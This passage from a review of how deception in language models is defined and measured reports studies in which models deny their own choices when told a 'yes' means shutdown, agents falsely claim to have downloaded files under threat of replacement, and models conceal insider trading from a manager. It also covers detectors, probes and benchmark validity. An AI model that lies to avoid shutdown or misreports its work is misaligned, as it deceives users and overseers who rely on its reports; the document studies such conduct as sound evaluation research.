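They then estimated how each kind affected the value customers got from their purchases, holding the other three constant. Before training, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 and unverified claims with a loss of 0.58. After training, the loss for paltering rose to 0.89, while the loss for unverified claims changed little, to 0.53. Empty rhetoric had no clear effect at either stage. These are statistical associations, and replies that palter may differ in other ways. Still, they suggest that a test limited to false statements would miss the kind of deception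 linked to the largest loss for these customers.

Human raters found the labels hard to apply. Their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The LLM judge agreed with the majority of raters 70% to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of the raters agreed. With agreement among raters this low, a different group could easily reach a different majority verdict on a borderline reply, so the judge's labels are best read as an estimate of how a crowd would vote. Low agreement affects the four labels more than the Bullshit Index, which only requires judging whether the assistant claimed that a product had a feature.

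### Scoring the letting case

Suppose the proposition is that the heating works, and that the tenant gives it a probability of 0.5 before the assistant replies, 0.9 after any reassuring reply and 0 after an honest one. MASK and belief misalignment give the following results for the assistant's actual reply and four alternatives.

| Reply to the tenant | MASK | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Residents love how cosy it is" (knows the heating is broken) | Evasive | 0.4 |
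| "The heating works" (knows it is broken) | Lie | 0.4 |
| "The heating works" (has wrong records) | Honest but inaccurate | 0.4 |
| Gives the rent and ignores the question | Evasive | 0 |
| "The heating is broken" | Honest | −0.5 |

Under MASK, the assistant's actual reply is probably not a lie, because it never commits the assistant to an answer about the heating. It would even count towards a good honesty score. If the proposition were about what former residents said, the same words could be a lie. MASK measures whether the assistant contradicted itself on the chosen proposition, which matters to anyone deciding whether they can believe what it says.

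The belief misalignment of 0.4 is |0 − 0.9| − |0 − 0.5|, on the raw scale, so it is not comparable with the published averages. It measures how much a reply worsens the tenant's understanding, and for her the first three replies are equally bad. A developer would need to fix them differently, since better records would fix only the third. Deceptive regret would be 0.4 for each of the first three replies and 0.5 for the honest one, so it would rank the honest reply as the worst.

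The Bullshit Index can't be calculated from a single reply. An evaluator could instead ask the assistant directly about the heating in 100 flats, half of which have working heating, and check that it knows which are which. Suppose it says "the heating works" for all 50 flats where that is true and for 45 of the 50 where it is false. The correlation is then about 0.23 and the index 0.77. These answers could come from an assistant that is nearly indifferent to the truth, as the index suggests, or from one that keeps close track of what is true and lies almost every time the truth would lose it a tenant.

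## What a misleading output shows about a model's beliefs and intentions

An assistant that tells 45 of 50 tenants their heating works when it is broken has misled them, to the landlord's advantage. Most people would conclude that it deceived them. Much research on language models similarly infers that a model deceived because its output was misleading and served a goal.

Shkolnikov (2026) challenges this inference in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* with a system made of two coins. The first coin determines whether the system writes that it will or will not trade on insider information. The second determines whether it writes that it will or will not admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system writes that it will trade and will not admit it. But the second coin's result doesn't depend on the first's, or on what the user will believe. Loading the coins would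 make this outcome more common without giving the system any reason to deceive.

Collecting more outputs may not show whether a model intends to mislead. A fraudster who denies insider trading whether or not he has done it gives the same answers as a coin with "will not" on both sides. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs something like Ward and colleagues' test for intention, which checks whether the fraudster's answers change when the denial no longer benefits him.

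### Four mistaken steps

Shkolnikov defines deceit as misrepresenting what the system knows, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective, which may come from outside the system. The paper describes four errors that can lead researchers to see deceit where there is none, and tests each on the models Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

The tests rely on how language models write, which is one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model scores every possible next token based on the text so far. A separate rule then picks either the token with the highest score or a random one, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. Shkolnikov says that a model prefers an answer if it gives that answer the higher score.

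*Deferred commitment* is the error of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. Shkolnikov told the models to choose secretly among ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so each model's state was also the same, and the runs could not have contained different secret choices. Yet when Shkolnikov then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers ranged over all ten. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

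Luo and colleagues asked models about a secret choice at several points in a game and interpreted the changing answers as drifting beliefs. In Shkolnikov's version, the drift almost disappeared once the text contained an actual choice. Confessions are hard to interpret for a similar reason. GPT-4o's statement to the MASK researchers that it had just lied may reflect only what any reader would conclude from the transcript.

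*Selection misattribution* is the mistake of assuming that a model preferred whatever it output. Shkolnikov showed the models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. Sometimes a model gave the true answer the higher score, but random sampling picked the false one. In cases where sampling could pick a false answer, about one sampled answer in five was false. There were only 123 such cases out of 480 for Gemma and 31 out of 480 for Qwen, so these errors were a small share of the total. Running a prompt several times would expose most of them, and they cannot explain why a model would give the same false answer nine times in ten.

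*Utility misattribution* is the error of assuming that a model prefers a false answer because that answer will mislead someone. The model may instead have a habit of saying "no". Shkolnikov adapted a scenario by Scheurer and colleagues in which the model plays Alpha, a trading system that has used a confidential tip about a merger. Its manager, Amy, asks whether it received non-public information before the announcement. Alpha's profits did not depend on the answer. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when the prompt said Amy knew nothing beyond Alpha's report than when it said she already knew about the tip. For Qwen the difference was 13 points.

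This is the paper's best evidence for something like deceit, since there is little point in lying to someone who knows the truth. But the effect depended heavily on wording. When concealment meant answering "no", the difference was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. When it meant answering "yes", the difference was 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen. A simpler possible explanation is that the models answered truthfully more often because the prompt stated the truth twice. The sentence about what Amy knows repeats that Alpha heard of the merger before it was public, which is the true answer to her question. A follow-up experiment with different wording was inconclusive.

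Giving Alpha the goal of maximising returns increased Gemma's concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the profits, on questions where concealing meant answering "no". It also increased concealment by 3 points when concealment would lose the profits, which a model pursuing that goal should not do. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did poorly on questions that tested whether they understood the payoffs.

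*Emergence misattribution* is the error of crediting a model with a strategy that its prompt or training supplied. One version of the prompt gave Alpha the goal of preserving its gains and explained that Alpha would lose them if it named the source. Another version also supplied the tactic of describing the trade as the result of public analysis. This addition increased the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The models were therefore much less inclined to conceal the source when they had to work out the tactic themselves, though this does not show that they can't work it out.

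Shkolnikov also argues that no existing experiment has shown a deceptive objective to be the model's own, because prompts, training or the surrounding software could always have supplied it. That seems correct, but it may be too strict a requirement for deception. Human fraudsters learn their methods from other people, and upbringing shapes what they want, yet they still deceive their victims. By Shkolnikov's own definition, an objective supplied from outside is enough for deceit. The origin of the objective matters for the further claim that the model is an agent with purposes of its own.

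### The case for judging behaviour alone

A person misled by an AI system suffers the same loss whichever mechanism misled her. Park and colleagues' survey of AI deception therefore defines it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, without requiring that the system have beliefs or goals. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, follow this definition but leave out the clause about pursuing an outcome. Both definitions are functional, meaning that they classify a system by what it does, so a regulator can count victims without first settling whether machines have minds. Shkolnikov accepts that functional deception can be harmful, and notes that old poker programs cost gamblers money.

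Without the clause that Shi and colleagues leave out, an assistant that regularly misinforms tenants because its records are wrong counts as deceiving them.

Shi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explanation for a misleading output. Suppose a model falsely says that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. It may be completing a familiar pattern, or agreeing with the user because training rewarded agreement, and they call both of these behavioural deception. Or it may be pursuing an aim that the user's false belief would serve, such as keeping the user engaged. They call this strategic deception only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading the user as a way to achieve it, and that it chose the output for that reason.

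The reason a model misleads affects which remedies will work. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that developers can measure flattery and train it away without deciding whether it is deception. A strategically deceptive model, however, might try to defeat the measurement. Past behaviour is enough for counting injuries, but predicting what a model will do once circumstances change requires some account of why it misleads.

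### One conversation, several questions

In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) tested whether models contradict themselves. A model picks an object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and answers a few general questions about it. The researchers then copy the whole conversation once for each object that is still possible, and in each copy they ask whether the model picked that object. An honest model says "yes" in exactly one copy. If the model says "no" in all of them, the researchers count the game as deceptive.

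The test covered three models, with about 300 games per condition. With no stakes, none of them denied every object. When told that a "yes" would lose the game, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied every object in 1.28% of games and Qwen3 235B in 0.32%. When they were also told that losing meant immediate shutdown, the rates rose to 26.72% for Gemini and 42.00% for Qwen3. GPT-4o never denied every object.

The models always picked the highest-scoring token, so random sampling cannot explain the contradictions. Varying the stakes also gave evidence that the models' answers depended on how bad the consequences of a "yes" would be, although the prompt had supplied the reason for avoiding one.

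A model can lie about its choice only if it has made one. Here, each reply had to include a field naming the selected object, so the choice was in the text and Shkolnikov's objection about secret numbers does not apply. But an evaluator with that record could compare it with the answer without copying the conversation. Without the record, a model that says "no" in every copy might never have settled on an object. Even with it, the model might have changed its selection in the copy that named its object, which breaks the rules but is different from denying the choice. Copying conversations is therefore a good test of consistency, but it is evidence of lying only where something else establishes what the model had chosen.

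### The same task with and without an inducement

*DECEPEVAL*, a benchmark by Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), tests AI agents on 1,532 pairs of tasks in 28 professional fields. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts, materials and tools, but the neutral version gives routine instructions, while the induced version adds pressure (such as a threat of replacement), an incentive, an opportunity to escape checking, or a conflict between goals. In a typical case, a tool reports that a file does not exist, and the agent is deceptive if it claims to have downloaded the file.

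The table gives the percentage of runs that an LLM judge labelled deceptive, for five of the nine models tested.

| Model | Tool use: neutral → induced | Coding: neutral → induced | Long tasks: neutral → induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 2.2 → 36.8 | 1.6 → 31.7 | 1.5 → 47.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0 → 54.8 | 4.9 → 40.1 | 3.1 → 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3 → 36.0 | 20.4 → 64.4 | 58.3 → 83.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8 → 80.6 | 4.3 → 21.9 | 21.7 → 99.5 |
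| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9 → 27.1 | 2.2 → 10.7 | 33.1 → 94.0 |

The rate rose for every model on every kind of task, by an average of 41.6 points. On a sample of 100 runs, the judge agreed with the combined verdict of five human annotators 97% of the time.

Pairing the tasks makes incompetence an unlikely explanation for the increase, because a model that cannot read an error message should fail in both versions. Pairing does less to rule out incompetence as a cause of the neutral rates. For example, Claude Opus 5's 58.3% on long tasks may include runs in which the agent lost track of a correction and repeated an outdated figure.

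An agent that misleads in response to an inducement may be carrying out someone else's strategy rather than its own. In one example of a conflict, a department wants to preserve the original conclusion of an insurance review without reopening the review. An agent could read that as an instruction to conceal the new evidence. Adding an inducement that rewards honest reports would help distinguish an agent that responds to rewards, which should become more honest, from one that is merely distracted by the extra text, which should not.

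A smaller experiment suggests that models respond to what an inducement implies. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tool-use tasks with an incentive, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity one by one. Deception fell from 58.7% with one inducement to 19.3% with all four, while refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The researchers suggest that adding inducements made it more obvious that the model was being invited to deceive. If so, tests that use only obvious inducements will underestimate how often a model deceives when the inducements are subtle.

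### Signs inside the model

Other researchers look for evidence of deception in a model's internal activity before it writes anything false. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, gave an agent based on Qwen3 14B tasks that it could not properly complete, for example because a download tool was broken. Some runs ended with an honest report of the problem and others with a fabricated result. The researchers trained a detector to predict the outcome from the model's internal activity before the step that revealed it.

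The detector's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random deceptive run as more suspicious than a random honest one, was 89.4%. Guessing would score 50%. The detector did about as well, at 90.4%, when trained and tested without the last seven steps before the decision. Scores based only on the opening steps were lower, averaging 51.2% after one step and 80.0% after ten.

Being able to predict a misleading output early in a run does not show that the agent had already planned it. The agent always picked the highest-scoring token, so its starting conditions largely determined how each run would end, whether or not it had a plan. The detector may have picked up on an agent that was stuck and kept going, with no representation of what the user would believe.

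Li and colleagues also pushed the model's activity toward the pattern typical of honest runs in runs that the detector flagged. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have ended deceptively, 121 became honest, while 13 of the 48 that would have ended honestly became deceptive. The activity therefore affects behaviour as well as predicting it, although the intervention might work by making the agent more willing to give up. Li and colleagues note that their labels describe behaviour and are not direct evidence of intent.

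A lie detector must identify what the model takes to be true, which has proved difficult. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts from outside their training data, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Training them on the original facts and on other negated sentences raised this only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in simple sentences.

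Those models are old, but a newer study, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), found a related weakness. The researchers trained 13 models to lie and checked their written reasoning for evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Lie detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt had told the model to lie. When the lying came from training, every detector based on internal activity or token probabilities did much worse.

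A simpler approach is to ask the model how likely its own answer is to be correct. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) found that low ratings identified deceptive answers with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt had asked for a falsehood, and up to 0.89 when it had not. The first figure is less impressive because a model told to answer incorrectly only has to recognise that it complied. Some models trained to answer falsely in response to a hidden trigger rated their false answers as likely to be true. The ratings alone cannot show whether the training had changed what these models believed or made their reports unreliable.

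Even a perfect lie detector could miss paltering, which is misleading someone without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can do this reliably. Detecting it requires evidence about what the model expects the listener to infer, as well as what the model believes.

### Is there a belief to contradict?

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for beliefs in a language model. Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches words together without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only predicts which words are likely to follow others, so it has no notion of truth or falsehood.

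Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of achieving it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make a profit. Keeping track of what is true could likewise help a model predict text. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model does this. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the argument that memorisation and shallow shortcuts explain everything language models do.

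The reply shows that models could have beliefs, but experimenters still need criteria for identifying one. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. An internal pattern must carry information about whether something is true, the model must use that pattern in its task, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong. A probe's accuracy is evidence only about the first condition. Interventions like that of Li and colleagues are evidence about the second, if researchers can show that the pattern concerns truth.

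Smith and colleagues take a more practical view, drawn from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts what it will do. People already do this when they say a program "thinks" they are using a different version of some software, and the description often helps them fix the problem.

The method works best when the observer already knows either the beliefs or the desires. If a dog wants food and walks to the cupboard, it probably believes there is food inside. With a language model, the observer is often unsure of both. Models also change their beliefs easily. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival developer's model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen had no such effect. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what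 it believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but honest. A test like MASK, which infers belief from answers given in a neutral setting, could mistake such a change for a lie.

Nearly all of a chatbot's observable behaviour is what it says, whereas an agent also takes actions, which can contradict its words. If a letting assistant tells a tenant the heating works and then books an engineer to repair it, that is fairly good evidence that it believes the heating is broken.

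### Apes, actors and intentions

Intentions are harder to establish than beliefs. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that people did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", researchers took this as evidence of language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted every sign his own chimpanzee, Nim, made. He found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a repetitive sixteen-sign request for an orange.

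Summerfield and colleagues criticise work on scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and using language that assumes the model has a mind. In a famous anecdote, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a hired worker would solve a visual puzzle for it. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested hiring someone and operated the web browser. In another study, the evidence that models hide their abilities came from models that researchers had told or trained to hide them.

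Another suggestion is to replace a sinister story with a dull one. A model told to pursue one goal and shown reasons for another may waver between them. This alarms nobody when the model is choosing which of two desserts to recommend, but it sounds like a struggle for survival when the choice is between obeying and avoiding shutdown.

Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, and some later work meets their demands. DECEPEVAL has matched controls and reports rates, and Shkolnikov varied what the recipient knew. Summerfield and colleagues' objection to mental language is harder to meet. They compare a model to an actor, who may play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. Smith and colleagues give an example from MASK, in which the model plays a secret service agent and the President asks whether some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied falsely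 that they were, but its reply included stage directions, such as "I snap to attention". It seems to have been writing fiction, which is not an attempt to deceive the reader.

The comparison with an actor works well for the imaginary President but not for a real tenant. A letting company also gives its assistant a role, but the tenant does not know that the assistant is playing one. An actor who posed as a letting agent and persuaded her to sign would have deceived her, whatever he felt about the part. The comparison does show that an experiment with one role is poor evidence of how the model will behave in another.

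Smith and colleagues replace the question of whether a model "really" intends to deceive with levels of deception taken from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators through its shape and cannot stop doing so. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without considering what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the other players will think. An experimenter can distinguish the dog's behavior from the poker player's by changing what the victim believes. If the dog keeps whining after its owner has clearly seen through the trick, it is probably acting from habit.

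### What each claim requires

An evaluator can use the same method on the letting assistant. The table lists four claims about the assistant, from easiest to hardest to establish.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Mental states involved |
|---|---|---|
| Its replies leave tenants with false beliefs about the heating | The facts, and what tenants believe before and after | The tenants' only |
| It says things that contradict its own information | The records it had, and evidence that it used them | A belief, at least in Dennett's sense |
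| It misleads tenants because they will be misled | Replies change when the tenant already knows the truth, or when misleading her gains nothing | A belief about the tenant, and an aim |
| The aim is its own | The aim does not come from the prompt, the training or the surrounding software | An aim that originated in the system |

The first claim is enough to warn tenants, withdraw the product or compare two assistants by the damage they do. A developer needs the second to know whether to correct the records or the assistant. The third is needed to accuse the assistant of deceiving in the traditional sense, or to predict that it will find new ways to mislead once the old ones are blocked. An experimenter could test the third claim by giving some tenants an inspection report on the broken heating and telling the assistant that those tenants have read it. To avoid the flaw in the experiment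 with Amy, the experimenter should show the assistant the report in every case, so that only the tenant's knowledge varies.

None of the first three claims requires consciousness. The fourth might matter for deciding whether to blame the assistant itself, but no experiment has yet established it for any language model. If an assistant satisfies the third claim, its company has a deceptive product, even if the whole strategy came from the company's own prompt.

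## How a definition becomes a score

Suppose an evaluator makes only the easiest claim about the letting assistant, that its replies leave tenants with false beliefs about the heating. She still has to decide which conversations to examine, who or what will label them, how much evidence a label needs, and how to combine the labels into one number. Another evaluator could use the same definition, make different choices, and report a very different rate.

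Social scientists have faced this problem for decades, because they also measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or social class. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that people who evaluate AI systems should borrow social scientists' methods.

### From a word to a number

Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework from political science that has four levels:

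- The background concept is everything that people mean by a word such as "deception".
- The systematised concept is the explicit definition that an evaluator selects from those meanings, including the observable signs that count.
- The instruments are the tools that apply the definition, such as test prompts, instructions for annotators, an LLM judge and a rule for adding up the results.
- The measurements are the numbers that come out.

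Their running example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator might systematise this by choosing particular groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and listing patterns of language that demean them, such as comparisons to animals or a disease. The instruments could be annotators who count each pattern in a system's output and a rule that adds the counts.

Carnap's explication covers the step from the background concept to the systematised one. Keeping that step separate from the instruments helps people see what they disagree about. Someone who objects that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational" disputes the definition, while someone who finds a bug in the addition disputes an instrument. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. For example, two popular tests for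 stereotyping don't specify whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, so each annotator has to decide.

### Does the score measure the concept?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes several kinds of evidence for it, three of which matter most for scores of harm and deception.

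**Content validity** is the extent to which a measure covers the important parts of a concept and nothing else. COMPAS, a program that scores the risk that US defendants will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest and includes arrests of innocent people.

**Convergent validity** is agreement with other sound measures of the same concept. A statistical model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test results gave Sarah Wysocki a low score. Her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents all thought she was excellent, which is a reason to doubt the model.

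A measure has **discriminant validity** if it is not linked to things it should not be tracking. Some US health-care programs look for the patients with the greatest needs by using models to predict whose care will cost the most. Care for Black patients had cost less than care for white patients with similar needs, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the score was partly measuring access. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

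A measure also has to be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Another teacher, Tim Clifford, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching probably hadn't improved that much. A reliable measure can still be wrong, since a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives the same reading whatever the temperature.

### Deception without intention

*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) presents software that requires an evaluator to write down each of these choices and then runs the test from that specification. Its worked example is deception by a general-purpose chatbot.

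They asked what could count as deception if the judge sees only a transcript and some supporting material, such as documents or the results of software tools. They considered restricting the concept to intentional falsehoods, but rejected this because a transcript alone does not reveal intention. They also rejected counting only plainly false statements, which would miss misleading omissions and exaggerated claims about sources. Their systematised concept is material misrepresentation, which has three parts:

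- The system commits itself to something, whether by stating it, implying it, leaving something out or agreeing with the user.
- The commitment conflicts with the reference basis, which is the material that the evaluator treats as fact, or expresses more certainty than that material supports.
- Correcting the commitment would plausibly change what the user understands, relies on or decides.

Obvious fiction, role-play and trivial errors do not count. If the system corrects itself later, the earlier misrepresentation still does.

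"Residents love how cosy it is" fits this definition well. If the reference basis records that the heating is broken, the reply implies something false, and correcting it would lead the tenant to go elsewhere. The definition therefore covers paltering, which MASK tends to miss, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate what the tenant believed or what the assistant wanted.

A model that misreads a document fails in the same way as one that lies about it, so a developer cannot tell from the score which fault to fix. Fogliato and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of intent, but many readers of a "deception rate" will assume intent. "Misrepresentation rate" would be a safer name.

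To measure the concept, they had a language model draft a scoring guide, which they edited into ten criteria. Six describe things a system should not do: make a false assertion, mislead by omission, fabricate evidence, misdescribe itself, agree without justification, or give in to pressure over several turns. The other four describe things it should do when appropriate, such as admitting uncertainty.

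They combined each of the six kinds of bad behaviour with each of four situations: the user relies on the answer, states a false premise, challenges a contradiction, or asks for an official account. They used five scenarios for each combination, 120 in total. In each scenario, xAI's Grok 4.3 played the user for up to six turns, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was both the system under test and the judge. A transcript passed only if it met every criterion that applied, and 82% passed.

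### How far the score moves

Fogliato and colleagues then changed the instruments one at a time, keeping the definition and the system under test the same.

| Change | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| The same judge scores the same transcripts five more times | 81–83% |
| New conversations from the same scenarios, three times | 82–87% |
| GPT-5.5 plays the user | Above 90% |
| The judge flags any plausible violation | About 80% |
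| The judge flags only unambiguous violations | Above 90% |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 is the judge | 80% |
| Grok 4.3 is the judge | 95% |

The rise with a different simulated user is hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 may have behaved better with that user, or the user may have given it fewer chances to go wrong.

Judges with similar pass rates can also disagree about individual cases. The overall pass rates of the GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 judges differed by two points, but at least one of them flagged 36 transcripts, and both flagged ten of those. Opus 4.7 more often objected to mild concessions under pressure, while GPT-5.5 more often objected to factual slips. When each judge gave one overall verdict instead of ten separate ones, both passed 84% of transcripts but still disagreed on 20.

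The choice of judge also affected which system looked best. Each row in the following table is a judge, and each column is a system under test.

| Judge | GPT-5.5 tested | Opus 4.7 tested | Grok 4.3 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each rank first when they are the judge, which fits earlier evidence that language models favour their own output. These figures therefore can't show which of the two is more honest. The comparison between Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 is more reliable because Opus 4.7 scores higher with every judge, although the gap is only two or three transcripts when Grok is the judge.

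The rule for combining criteria matters too, because one failure is enough to fail a transcript. If all ten criteria applied and the judge wrongly marked a violation 2% of the time on each, independently, it would fail 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of the transcripts of a system that never misrepresented anything. The failure rate in the original run was also 18%, but Fogliato and colleagues did not measure how often their judge raises false alarms, so the match does not show that the 18% is noise. Splitting a scoring guide into finer criteria can still make a system look worse when its behaviour is the same.

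### What most safety tests leave out

ASSERT tests whole conversations, which is unusual. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, of which 143 (68%) rely on isolated exchanges in which the model replies once. Such tests cannot detect a system that starts out honest but gives way when the user pushes back.

Yu and colleagues also found that 170 benchmarks (81%) test only for risks that researchers already know well, and that 166 (79%) rely mainly on a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative, but the overall pattern is clear. A pass-or-fail rate, like a count of the people a system leaves worse off, does not measure how large each loss is.

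Such a rate also leaves out how often a situation arises. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate by the share of real queries that are of the relevant kind. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones. In a collection of real conversations, about 0.05% of queries were about self-harm and about 0.14% were hateful. The products are roughly 1 and 7 failures per 100,000 queries. Hateful queries therefore lead to about six times as many estimated failures, although their failure rate in the test is only about twice as high. This estimate assumes that real queries are about as hard to refuse as the test prompts.

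### Do tests with the same label agree?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked convergent and discriminant validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouping the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and comparing the resulting model rankings. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because they barely separated the models and four because the results depended on how a model formatted its answers.

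Scores on tests of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly correlated with one another. But reasoning tests correlated about as well with knowledge tests as with other reasoning tests, so the two kinds of test may not measure separate abilities. Among safety tests, which covered bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content, the correlation between two tests of the same concept was often close to zero or negative.

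These tests may agree poorly because "bias" covers several things that vary independently, as "deception" covers both lying and paltering. In that case, each test could still be good, but no single test could measure the whole concept.

BBQ, a widely used test of bias, seems to measure reasoning instead. In a typical item, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the passage. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that developers report when they release a commercial model.

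They also found that tests with the same scoring method tended to rank models alike. When they grouped tests by whether they use an LLM judge, sharing a method strongly predicted similar rankings, and sharing a concept did not predict them at all. When they distinguished three methods, sharing a concept had about half as large an effect as sharing a method. This analysis covered only tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, so the balance may differ for other concepts.

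### Swapping prompts and scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how much of the disagreement comes from scoring. They separated the prompts from the scorers in five benchmarks that test how models respond to harmful requests. A scorer consists of a judge model, its instructions and a threshold for calling a reply unsafe. Each of 13 openly available models answered every prompt once, and all five scorers scored each answer, so differences between scorers cannot come from the models.

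The share of unsafe replies varied by a typical standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and the prompts stayed fixed, compared with 9.9 points when the prompts changed and the scorer stayed fixed. The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. Their design does not separate the effect of the judge from the effects of its instructions or threshold. In the ASSERT experiments, which changed these one at a time, both the judge and the threshold mattered.

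The most extreme scorer, from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, rated 97% of the replies to that benchmark's prompts as unsafe, because it treats almost anything resembling an answer as a failure. The other four scorers rated between 12% and 45% of replies to those prompts as unsafe. The lowest figure came from JailbreakBench, which requires specific harmful details for that label.

The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same places whatever the combination, while those in the middle moved a good deal. One model adapted for finance ranged over nine places out of 13. Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the kind of request. For fraud, the average correlation between their rankings was 0.84. For privacy it was only 0.29, compared with 0.69 between privacy and other topics within the same benchmark. A model's privacy ranking therefore depended more on the choice of benchmark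 than on anything specific to privacy.

"Harm" in these benchmarks means willingness to help with a dangerous request. None of the scorers identifies a victim, assigns utilities or chooses a default, so a reply that repeats instructions available in any public library can count as unsafe even if it leaves nobody worse off. The scores may have other uses, but they do not estimate harm as a loss compared with what would otherwise have happened.

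### Annotators, judges and what happens to their labels

Evaluators usually check an LLM judge against human labels. But people also disagree, as they did over paltering in the Bullshit Index study, and raw agreement can make them look more consistent than they are. If two annotators each call a random 5% of conversations deceptive without reading any, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. A common remedy is Cohen's kappa:

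κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two annotators actually agree on 95% of conversations, kappa is 0.045 / 0.095, or about 0.47, which is far less impressive than 95%. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no statistic of this kind. The papers were chosen to illustrate particular problems, so the share across the field may differ.

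Perfect agreement would not be enough either, because everyone can apply a bad rule consistently. Caban cites a benchmark on which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

Labels can also be right and have no effect on the score. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's assistant for ordering food and drink. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic check passed every one, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations that also all passed, the LLM judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125. Its scoring guide had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about orders and confirmations under "brand voice". The automatic check did not use the judge's scores in any case, and failed a conversation only if the software broke down or violated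 a fixed rule. Running known failures through the whole process would have exposed the fault quickly.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

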